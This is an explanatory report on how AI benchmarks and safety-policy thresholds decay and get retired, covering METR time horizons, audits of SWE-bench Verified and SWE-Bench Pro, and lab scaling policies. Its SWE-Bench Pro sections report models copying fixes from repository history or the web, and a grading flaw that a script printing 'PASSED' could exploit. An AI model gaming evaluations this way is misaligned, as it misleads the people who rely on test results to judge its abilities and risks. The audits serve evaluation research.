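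METR has since tried a different kind of measure while also extending the old one. In July 2026 it introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is better value. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure credits partial progress and does not require ever longer tasks. But so far it has been applied to only one project, and the estimated human cost, about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, relies partly on interviews with two contributors.

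In November METR published a new assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR kept the time horizon and added much longer tasks. METR also added open-ended work that requires judgement. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but METR has to rely more on estimates of how long a person would take to do them. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but they need human graders, who are slower and may disagree.

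### Detecting decay

Evaluators have four main ways to check whether a metric has gone bad, and each has a blind spot:

| Method | What it detects best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh replacement questions | Memorised answers | Faults that old and new questions share, such as a weak grader |
| Transcript review | Cheating and broken tools | Memorised answers, and reasoning the model doesn't write down |
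| Audits of failed tasks | Wrong answer keys and impossible tasks | Wrong answers that the grader accepted |
| Comparison with real use | Tests that don't resemble the work | The reason for the difference |

Fresh questions may be harder than the old ones, so evaluators learn more by testing several models. If all of them drop by about the same amount, the new questions are probably harder, but a model that drops much further than the rest may have seen the old questions. The new set also has to be large, because for a model that scores about 80%, a five-point drop between two sets of 500 questions is barely distinguishable from chance.

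Reviewing transcripts takes time. METR's evaluations involve about 1,000 runs. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, which several people then check. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Memorised answers are hard to find this way, because a model may write down a memorised solution without any sign of where it came from.

Audits of failed tasks become more efficient as scores rise. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible. When the best model scores 50%, those tasks make up a fifth of its failures, but at 80% they make up half. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified focused on failed tasks in this way, but correcting only unfair failures can only raise scores. Wrong patches can also pass, as *SWE-Bench+* found, so a fair audit also needs a random sample of successes.

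Comparing the time horizon with real use addresses the most basic criticism of it. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace human workers, because its tasks are so artificial. METR itself has noted that a program scores every task, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. San Joaquin and colleagues would class this artificiality as an invalidated assumption, which usually calls for full retirement, while a shortage of long tasks calls only for adding more.

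In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The projected horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times paid outsiders, while an expert who knows the project may finish a task up to ten times faster. Even after a full tenfold correction, the projected horizons would still be three to four times as long.

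Figures from real use also have biases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code, so the average depends on what staff ask the agents to do. If staff delegate harder work as the agents improve, the average will understate their progress. OpenAI also decides which data to publish.

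However, a METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that agents have done better than their measured time horizons suggested on some very clearly specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. The time horizon therefore seems too high for messy work and too low for some unusually well-defined work. That is a reason to limit the claims people base on it, but not necessarily to abandon the metric.

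### Too late or too early

Keeping a worn-out metric can mislead people. On a saturated test, chance may decide which model ranks first. If two equally good models each score about 90% on 500 questions and their errors are independent, their scores will differ by at least two points roughly 30% of the time. San Joaquin and colleagues add that outdated benchmarks waste money and allow "safety-washing", in which a company presents progress on a poor measure as progress on safety. They expect retirement to come late by default, because both a benchmark's creators and the companies that do well on it have something to lose.

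Delay in retiring a metric is most dangerous when a low score permits a release. A test whose longest tasks take 16 hours cannot distinguish a model with a 20-hour time horizon from one with a 200-hour horizon, and a developer could treat both as equally safe.

Retiring a metric too early makes it hard to compare new results with old ones. Even repairing a metric can change its results substantially. In January 2026, METR revised its task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5, although neither model had changed. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth over a year from a factor of 4.6 to 6.9. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

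Retiring a metric early can also discard a measure that still works for one purpose. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to include uncertainty in human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time horizons may therefore be a fair guide to the speed of progress even if they are a poor basis for a rule that takes effect at a specific horizon, such as ten hours.

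The trend also needs careful reading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A replacement has its own undiscovered faults, and a low standard for retirement would let developers attack any test they do badly on. Evaluators have good reason to stop relying on a doubtful safety test early when a missed danger could be severe, provided they don't treat the missing result as a pass. They can be more patient with a metric meant to track progress over many years.

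Running the old and new versions side by side makes their results easier to compare, but only while the older models are still available. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models in January 2026. Some of the others were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend, some needed major changes to the harness, and companies had already withdrawn others.

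## How have AI benchmarks been retired so far, and who decided?

Nobody has the authority to retire a benchmark for the whole field. A benchmark goes out of use when the organisations that quote it each decide to stop. In 2026 OpenAI stopped using two benchmarks from the SWE-bench family within five months, while other organisations dropped, repaired or kept using the same tests.

### OpenAI builds and drops SWE-bench Verified

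OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500 of them. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, so it selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI confirmed serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

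In 49 of these tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they rejected correct solutions that differed from the original programmer's. One task asked for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The original programmer had written a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests tried to load a function with that name. The task description never mentioned that name, so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail.

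In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One task came from a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that had fixed three bugs. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the bug they had been told about and still failed.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and faulty tasks are more common among those. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the true share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited tasks are also faulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, however, gave 59.4% as the share of all the benchmark's tasks.

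### Solutions from memory

OpenAI also had evidence that models had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, a Django task, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A separate model judged the replies and, in the strongest cases, another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview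 reproduced a fix from the task's identification number alone.

This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points that added to their scores. A later result suggests that memory and good guesses together could raise scores a lot. Morph, a company that sells coding models, has a page titled *SWE-bench Pro* that lists a developer-reported score of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI had found faulty.

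The creators of the original SWE-bench were less pessimistic than OpenAI. They maintained that the benchmark would not be saturated until scores reached 87% to 95%, according to *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Latent Space's interview with two of the OpenAI staff involved. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The higher figures are still possible if a capable model can pass some of the faulty tasks by guessing a likely function name. But if the last few points depend on such guesses, the benchmark is a poor way to rank the best models, even before it is saturated.

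The scores could also be too generous. In March, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reported that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests, after allowing for disagreement among maintainers. METR did not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because they had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would.

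### Did OpenAI gain from the decision?

OpenAI was in a good position to judge the benchmark, since the teams that dropped it had helped build it. But OpenAI also sold models that the benchmark ranked. The Decoder suggested a possible strategic motive, because a contaminated test can make rivals, especially developers of open models, look better than they are.

However, OpenAI recommended a successor on which its own models were behind, SWE-Bench Pro. Latent Space pointed out that even Google's Gemini 3 was ahead of them on it. OpenAI also published evidence of contamination in both its own model and its rivals' models.

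### SWE-Bench Pro

The data company Scale AI had designed SWE-Bench Pro to be harder to memorise. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects, divided into three sets. The public set, which most published scores refer to, has 731 tasks from projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code in commercial products. Scale hoped that this would keep the code out of training data. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of startups, and Scale holds back the other 858. People rewrote the task descriptions to include the requirements a programmer would need. The original fixes changed an average of 107 lines in four files.

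The best models scored about 23% on the public set at first, and eight months later the top score was 80.3%. Some of this rise came from different test conditions rather than better models. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale's first tests, but Scale's leaderboard now lists it at 41.8%. This may be because the leaderboard mixes runs limited to 50 steps with runs that allowed 250 steps and had no cost limit. If so, looser limits could account for about 18 points of the 57-point rise.

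Scores also depended on the harness. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that switched its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, tested GPT-5.4 with the same simple harness it used for every model. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a score of 50.5% with that harness and 54.7% with OpenAI's own coding tool. OpenAI had reported 57.7%.

### Looking up the fix

A more serious flaw in SWE-Bench Pro was that each task came with the project's full recorded history, including the later fix. The same flaw let IQuest-Coder-V1 copy fixes on SWE-bench. A user had reported the flaw in SWE-Bench Pro to Scale in 2025, before OpenAI recommended the benchmark. OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro for contamination and found much less than in Verified, but its method tested only what models remembered, not what they could look up while they worked.

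CAIS found the problem when it set up its dashboard. It hid the history and blocked access to GitHub in its own copy of the benchmark. It also warned that the standard copies might still be vulnerable.

In May 2026 a startup called Datacurve published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro along with its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten models or model settings three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether the solutions were right. Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 had copied the fix from the code's recorded history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

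The audit also compared the judge's verdicts with those of the benchmark's own graders. SWE-Bench Pro's graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. VentureBeat added these figures and concluded that about a third of the verdicts were wrong. That is right only if both figures are shares of all the runs. If 8.5% is the share of wrong solutions that passed and 24% is the share of correct solutions that failed, the overall error rate is between the two. DeepSWE's rates were 0.3% and 1.1%, but Datacurve had a commercial interest in the comparison, and no human reviewer checked the judge's verdicts.

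In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports on Cursor's audit, in which an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The model found the fix on the public web in 57% of the transcripts and in the recorded history in 9%. Of the successful runs, 63% relied on a retrieved fix.

Cursor then repeated the test with the history removed and the internet blocked, apart from sites for installing software:

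| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

Claude Opus 4.8's score dropped much less than the amount of copying would suggest. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of its 87 points, but it lost only 14 when it could no longer retrieve them, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks on its own. Scale later found a similar pattern in a leading model that had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, or 68%. The share of runs in which a model copies an answer is therefore a poor estimate of how much its score is inflated.

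Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, had the largest drop in the study. Jain writes that Cursor therefore does not treat the model's standard SWE-Bench Pro score as reliable. Cursor had little to gain from publishing this, which makes the audit more credible. The size of the drop also depended on the instructions, since models tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

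### Artificial Analysis changes its ranking

In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index, a ranking of AI coding tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models had copied solutions from the code's recorded history.

The change raised the score of OpenAI's Codex tool running GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, moving it past Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code running Fable 5 took first place with 77.

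The index had three parts. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on the SWE-Bench Pro part, so if the parts counted equally, its 11-point rise in the average means it scored about 64 on DeepSWE. None of these tools had changed, but someone choosing between the two companies by their rank in the index might have chosen differently a week later.

The new ranking may not be more accurate than the old one. GPT-5.5 did not copy fixes in Datacurve's audit, so it had probably been at a disadvantage on SWE-Bench Pro. But DeepSWE also has shorter instructions than SWE-Bench Pro and solutions more than five times as long. Datacurve created DeepSWE to replace SWE-Bench Pro, and had just published the audit criticising the older benchmark.

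DeepSWE lasted about four months. According to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, FrontierCode, a benchmark by the coding-agent company Cognition, replaced it in October, and a new version of FrontierCode followed in November. FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code change, which addresses METR's criticism of SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks are not public, and an attempt scores zero if the model looked up the original solution.

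### OpenAI's second audit

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July, four and a half months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that began with an automatic filter. The filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways:

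- **Agents with a human supervisor.** AI agents based on Codex investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a truly unclear instruction from one that a programmer could work out. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- **Engineers.** Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before they saw the results of the automatic analysis. They sent disagreements for further review. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

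OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The engineers agreed with the agents on the kind of fault in 74% of cases, but more often thought that a task had several faults. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common verdict was that the main problem was weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. The agents' figure was 4.1%.

Some of the faults were tiny. The Decoder reports that in one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

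These percentages refer to the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% from February, and they leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed. OpenAI's first audit confirmed faults in 16.4% of Verified but looked only at hard tasks, so we can't tell from the two results which benchmark was worse. OpenAI had recommended the replacement before auditing it in the way that had just led it to abandon Verified.

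OpenAI had more to gain from the withdrawal this time. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports a top score of 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The withdrawal also came the same week OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI did not name a replacement benchmark, but called for new ones written from scratch by experienced software developers.

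### Scale repairs the benchmark

The best evidence that OpenAI was right about the faults comes from Scale itself, which released a repaired version of the public set in September. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version and cites OpenAI's estimate without disputing it. Dan, Da and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, so about two-thirds of the benchmark changed.

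That is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but about half of the affected tasks had problems only with the grading software or the computer environment, which OpenAI had not counted as a separate kind of fault. Excluding these and a few miscellaneous cases leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. The most common fault among them was a test that required something missing from the instructions.

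AI agents helped find the faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking what the agents flagged. If an instruction left something out, the engineers added it. If the fault was in a test, they usually discarded the task, because changing a test to fit the instructions would change what the benchmark measures. When they corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. Scale kept the correction only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

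To prevent copying, Dan and colleagues also deleted the later history and cut off the internet while the model worked. They graded each solution on a fresh copy of the system. In the old setup, a program that solved nothing could get full marks by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED".

The repaired benchmark was saturated almost at once. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. The top two systems failed four and six tasks, and Dan and colleagues say this difference does not reflect ability. They argue that the benchmark is still useful for comparing cheaper models, measuring cost, and checking that a new version of a product is no worse than the previous one. They also selected 51 of the harder tasks, on which scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%.

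The repair did not make the tests strict enough to catch every wrong answer. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) took 100 tasks from the new version and found that the tests for 23 of them would accept an incorrect fix. One of these tasks was to write a program that rewrites search queries, and a table of the 16 queries used in the tests was enough to pass. On DeepSWE, the study found an incorrect fix that passed for only nine of 112 tasks. It looked for wrong answers that could pass, so it does not show how often models submit them.

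Another team released its own repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, at about the same time. It corrects 102 tasks and blocks a list of websites, whereas Scale's version blocks the whole internet. There are now three versions of SWE-Bench Pro, and their scores are not comparable.

### Who kept reporting the old scores

In October, Scale's leaderboard still listed results for the original 731 tasks, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 first at 61.5%. Scale Labs did not mention OpenAI's withdrawal there, and still wrote in the introduction that the top models scored around 23%.

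Developers also kept publishing scores on both benchmarks. Morph reproduces tables that the website llm-stats compiled from developers' own figures. The SWE-bench Verified table includes Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in April and June, after OpenAI had dropped the benchmark. It also includes models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Google. The SWE-Bench Pro table lists Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, at 89.9%. It also has scores for the GPT-5.6 models, although OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in the week it released them. It has no score for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

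Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still presents results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its computers. It also blocks internet access and deletes later repository history. Less than two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Epoch had upgraded its testing harness and retested important models.

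Epoch's precautions stop models from copying solutions during the test, but not from using solutions they memorised in training. Epoch's estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks contain errors is also lower than the 16.4% OpenAI confirmed. Still, the label warns readers, and the results help show change over several years, which is a more modest use than deciding which of two leading models is better.

### GLUE and the Open LLM Leaderboard

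Some earlier retirements were less contentious. GLUE, a set of nine tests of language understanding, came out in 2018. Its creators, mostly academics, expected it to last longer than it did. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above their estimate of 87.1 for people without special training.

GLUE's creators prepared a replacement, SuperGLUE, with researchers from Facebook. They asked other researchers to suggest tasks, received about 30 proposals, and looked for tasks that educated adults could do but current systems could not. SuperGLUE kept two of GLUE's tasks in some form and added harder ones. The old leaderboard stayed open so researchers could switch when they were ready. SuperGLUE did not last long either, as models passed its human score in early 2021.

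The researchers who built GLUE also controlled its replacement, SuperGLUE, and did not sell any of the top-scoring models. Their reason for retiring GLUE could be checked without an audit, because anyone could see that models had scored above the human level. Confirming that a SWE-bench task is faulty, by contrast, may take six engineers.

Hugging Face closed its Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025. The company had used it since 2023 to test open models on the same tasks and computers, and had evaluated more than 13,000 of them. In June 2024 it had replaced all six tests with harder ones because scores had levelled off and some models showed signs of contamination. Its staff said they were closing the leaderboard because the tests were becoming obsolete and could lead developers to work on the wrong things. Hugging Face archived the results online and did not start a third version.

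Organisations that combine many tests in one index can drop a test more quietly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis replaced three saturated tests in its general index and kept seven others. Readers still saw a single ranking, but the index scores no longer measured the same thing as before.

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its creators chose to keep developing it after models had saturated it. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the faults that the high scores had exposed and released the corrected benchmark as version 1.1. They also added 19 tasks, mostly from fields the original had not covered, such as physics and engineering, to test whether the agents' skill carried over.

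### Comparing the decisions

| | SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro, June 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026 | GLUE, 2019 | Open LLM Leaderboard, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | OpenAI, which had built it | Artificial Analysis, which used it in an index | OpenAI, which had recommended it | Its creators | Hugging Face, which ran it |
| Evidence | Audit of 138 hard tasks, and recall by three models | Models had copied fixes | Audit of 286 flagged tasks | Top score above the human estimate | Judgement that the tests were becoming obsolete |
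| Interest | Sold models that the test ranked, but was behind on the successor | Needed readers to trust its ranking | Was well behind Anthropic on the test | Credit for the successor | Hosted the models it ranked |
| Notice | Took effect on announcement, though OpenAI had already begun to report Pro | New version of the index | Took effect on announcement | Successor launched while GLUE stayed open | Announced at closure |
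| Chance of appeal | No formal procedure | No formal procedure | No formal procedure | None, but outsiders could propose new tasks | No formal procedure |
| Past scores | Others still publish them, Epoch AI with a warning | Left out of the new index | Still on Scale's leaderboard | Stayed online | Kept as an archive |

The closest thing to an appeal in these cases was the public page where users of SWE-Bench Pro report problems to Scale. Morph describes several reports from 2026. One, about a task whose instructions contradicted its test, was still open six weeks later. In another, a team asked Scale not to publish the team's score of 570 out of 731 because they had adjusted their system after seeing which tasks it failed. Anyone could file a report, but Scale had no deadline for acting on it. The 2025 report that models could read the fix in the recorded history was correct, but the benchmark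 still included that history when Datacurve examined it in May 2026.

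## What happens when a safety policy or a law depends on the metric?

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, nobody's legal duties changed, and other developers could keep reporting their scores. Retiring a test is harder when its score determines whether a company must add safeguards to a model or report it to a regulator. Dropping the test may remove the only trigger for the safeguard, but a company that keeps using a test that no longer works may certify a dangerous model as safe.

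Many safety tests are meant to rule out a danger. Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards unless a model fails at least half of a set of research tasks. A model that fails most of them probably can't automate research, assuming it tried its best. Once models pass nearly all the tasks, their scores don't prove they can automate research, because real research may be much harder. The company then has to decide whether to add the safeguards anyway, build a harder test or rely on other evidence.

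### Who sets and changes the thresholds

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The policies define capability thresholds, abilities that call for stronger safeguards, and the companies use evaluations to judge whether a model has them.

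The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI runs automated tests and has experts investigate further where necessary. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, including on changes to the framework, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change publicly.

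The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels". The company runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one, and governance bodies inside Google decide whether the case for release is good enough.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to give advance notice or invite comments.

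Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. An outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model above the threshold for automating AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk.

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists revised thresholds for both AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, the company found that it had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it considered better. It did so without amending the policy, which could be read as requiring an amendment first.

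### A staff survey in place of the tests

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, one of its thresholds at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that its scores had roughly reached the level above which scores alone could not rule this out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its employees. The employees' estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700% (lifearchitect, *The Memo*, 2026).

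METR reviewed the evidence, including some that Anthropic had not published. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a survey of 16 people. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at nearly zero.

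Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly. METR found no sign of strong pressure but saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only on the answers that implied a higher risk was unlikely to raise the final estimate. OpenAI's audits of failed coding tasks were one-sided in the same way.

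METR also objected to telling employees in the survey that their answers would help rule a threshold in or out. And it thought the threshold could miss a dramatic speed-up in research if AI didn't replace every researcher. For example, AI could run and analyse all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research, not on the survey. Much of that evidence became available only after the release, so it couldn't have supported the original decision. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%.

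Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reached a similar conclusion in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought releasing the model was probably right, but that the system for making such decisions had broken down and that other companies' systems were worse.

Anthropic's policy required a detailed case about the risk of sabotage once a model crossed the threshold. As a precaution, the company wrote such a report for Opus 4.6 even though it judged that the model had not crossed it. This is a sensible approach when a test can no longer be used to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the safeguard doesn't depend on the disputed judgement. It works best for safeguards that are easy enough to apply even when they may not be needed.

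### From fixed levels to arguments

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The old versions tied each threshold to a fixed level of protection. In the new one, Anthropic calls for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, and says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

This avoids binding the company to a test that may be useless within months. But Anthropic also judges whether its own argument is strong enough. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. He also notes that Anthropic had dropped its cyber threshold and compute-based checkpoints, while OpenAI and Google still treat cyber ability as a core test. GovAI is more favourable, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments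 the company won't follow.

A model now meets the research threshold if either of two conditions holds. The first is that it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the rate of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, from three times as much computation used three times as efficiently, a year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

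Anthropic soon had to apply this definition to a borderline case. On 5 November 2026, METR published an investigation based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

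Four days later, Anthropic reached the opposite judgement about Claude Mythos 5.2 in the model's system card, though with uncertainty. The next day, the company told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the progress Anthropic expects. The policy covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect".

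Mowshowitz disagrees with the card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he cites an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that Anthropic therefore couldn't rule out a doubling. Because the interval includes 2, whether Mythos 5.2 meets the threshold depends on the burden of proof. It does if Anthropic must apply the safeguards unless it can rule out a doubling, but not if someone must first show that a doubling has happened.

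Outsiders can't easily check the estimate either, because Anthropic removed much of METR's analysis before publication. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others move faster.

### Biology and hacking

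Biological tests also rely on judgement, and it is often unclear what result would change the verdict. Anthropic has a threshold for models that can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model below this threshold "with some uncertainty".

To evaluate Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic had teams use it to work on scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model was below the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the decision. The estimate had risen by almost 80% in one generation, and readers had no stated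 limit to compare it with.

Tests of hacking ability have lost their usefulness faster. Mowshowitz describes one, ExploitBench, as essentially saturated by Mythos 5.2. The model solved 341 of the 869 tasks in another, ExploitGym, which includes some impossible tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that agents built by the security company Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 the company had dismissed those tests as "useless".

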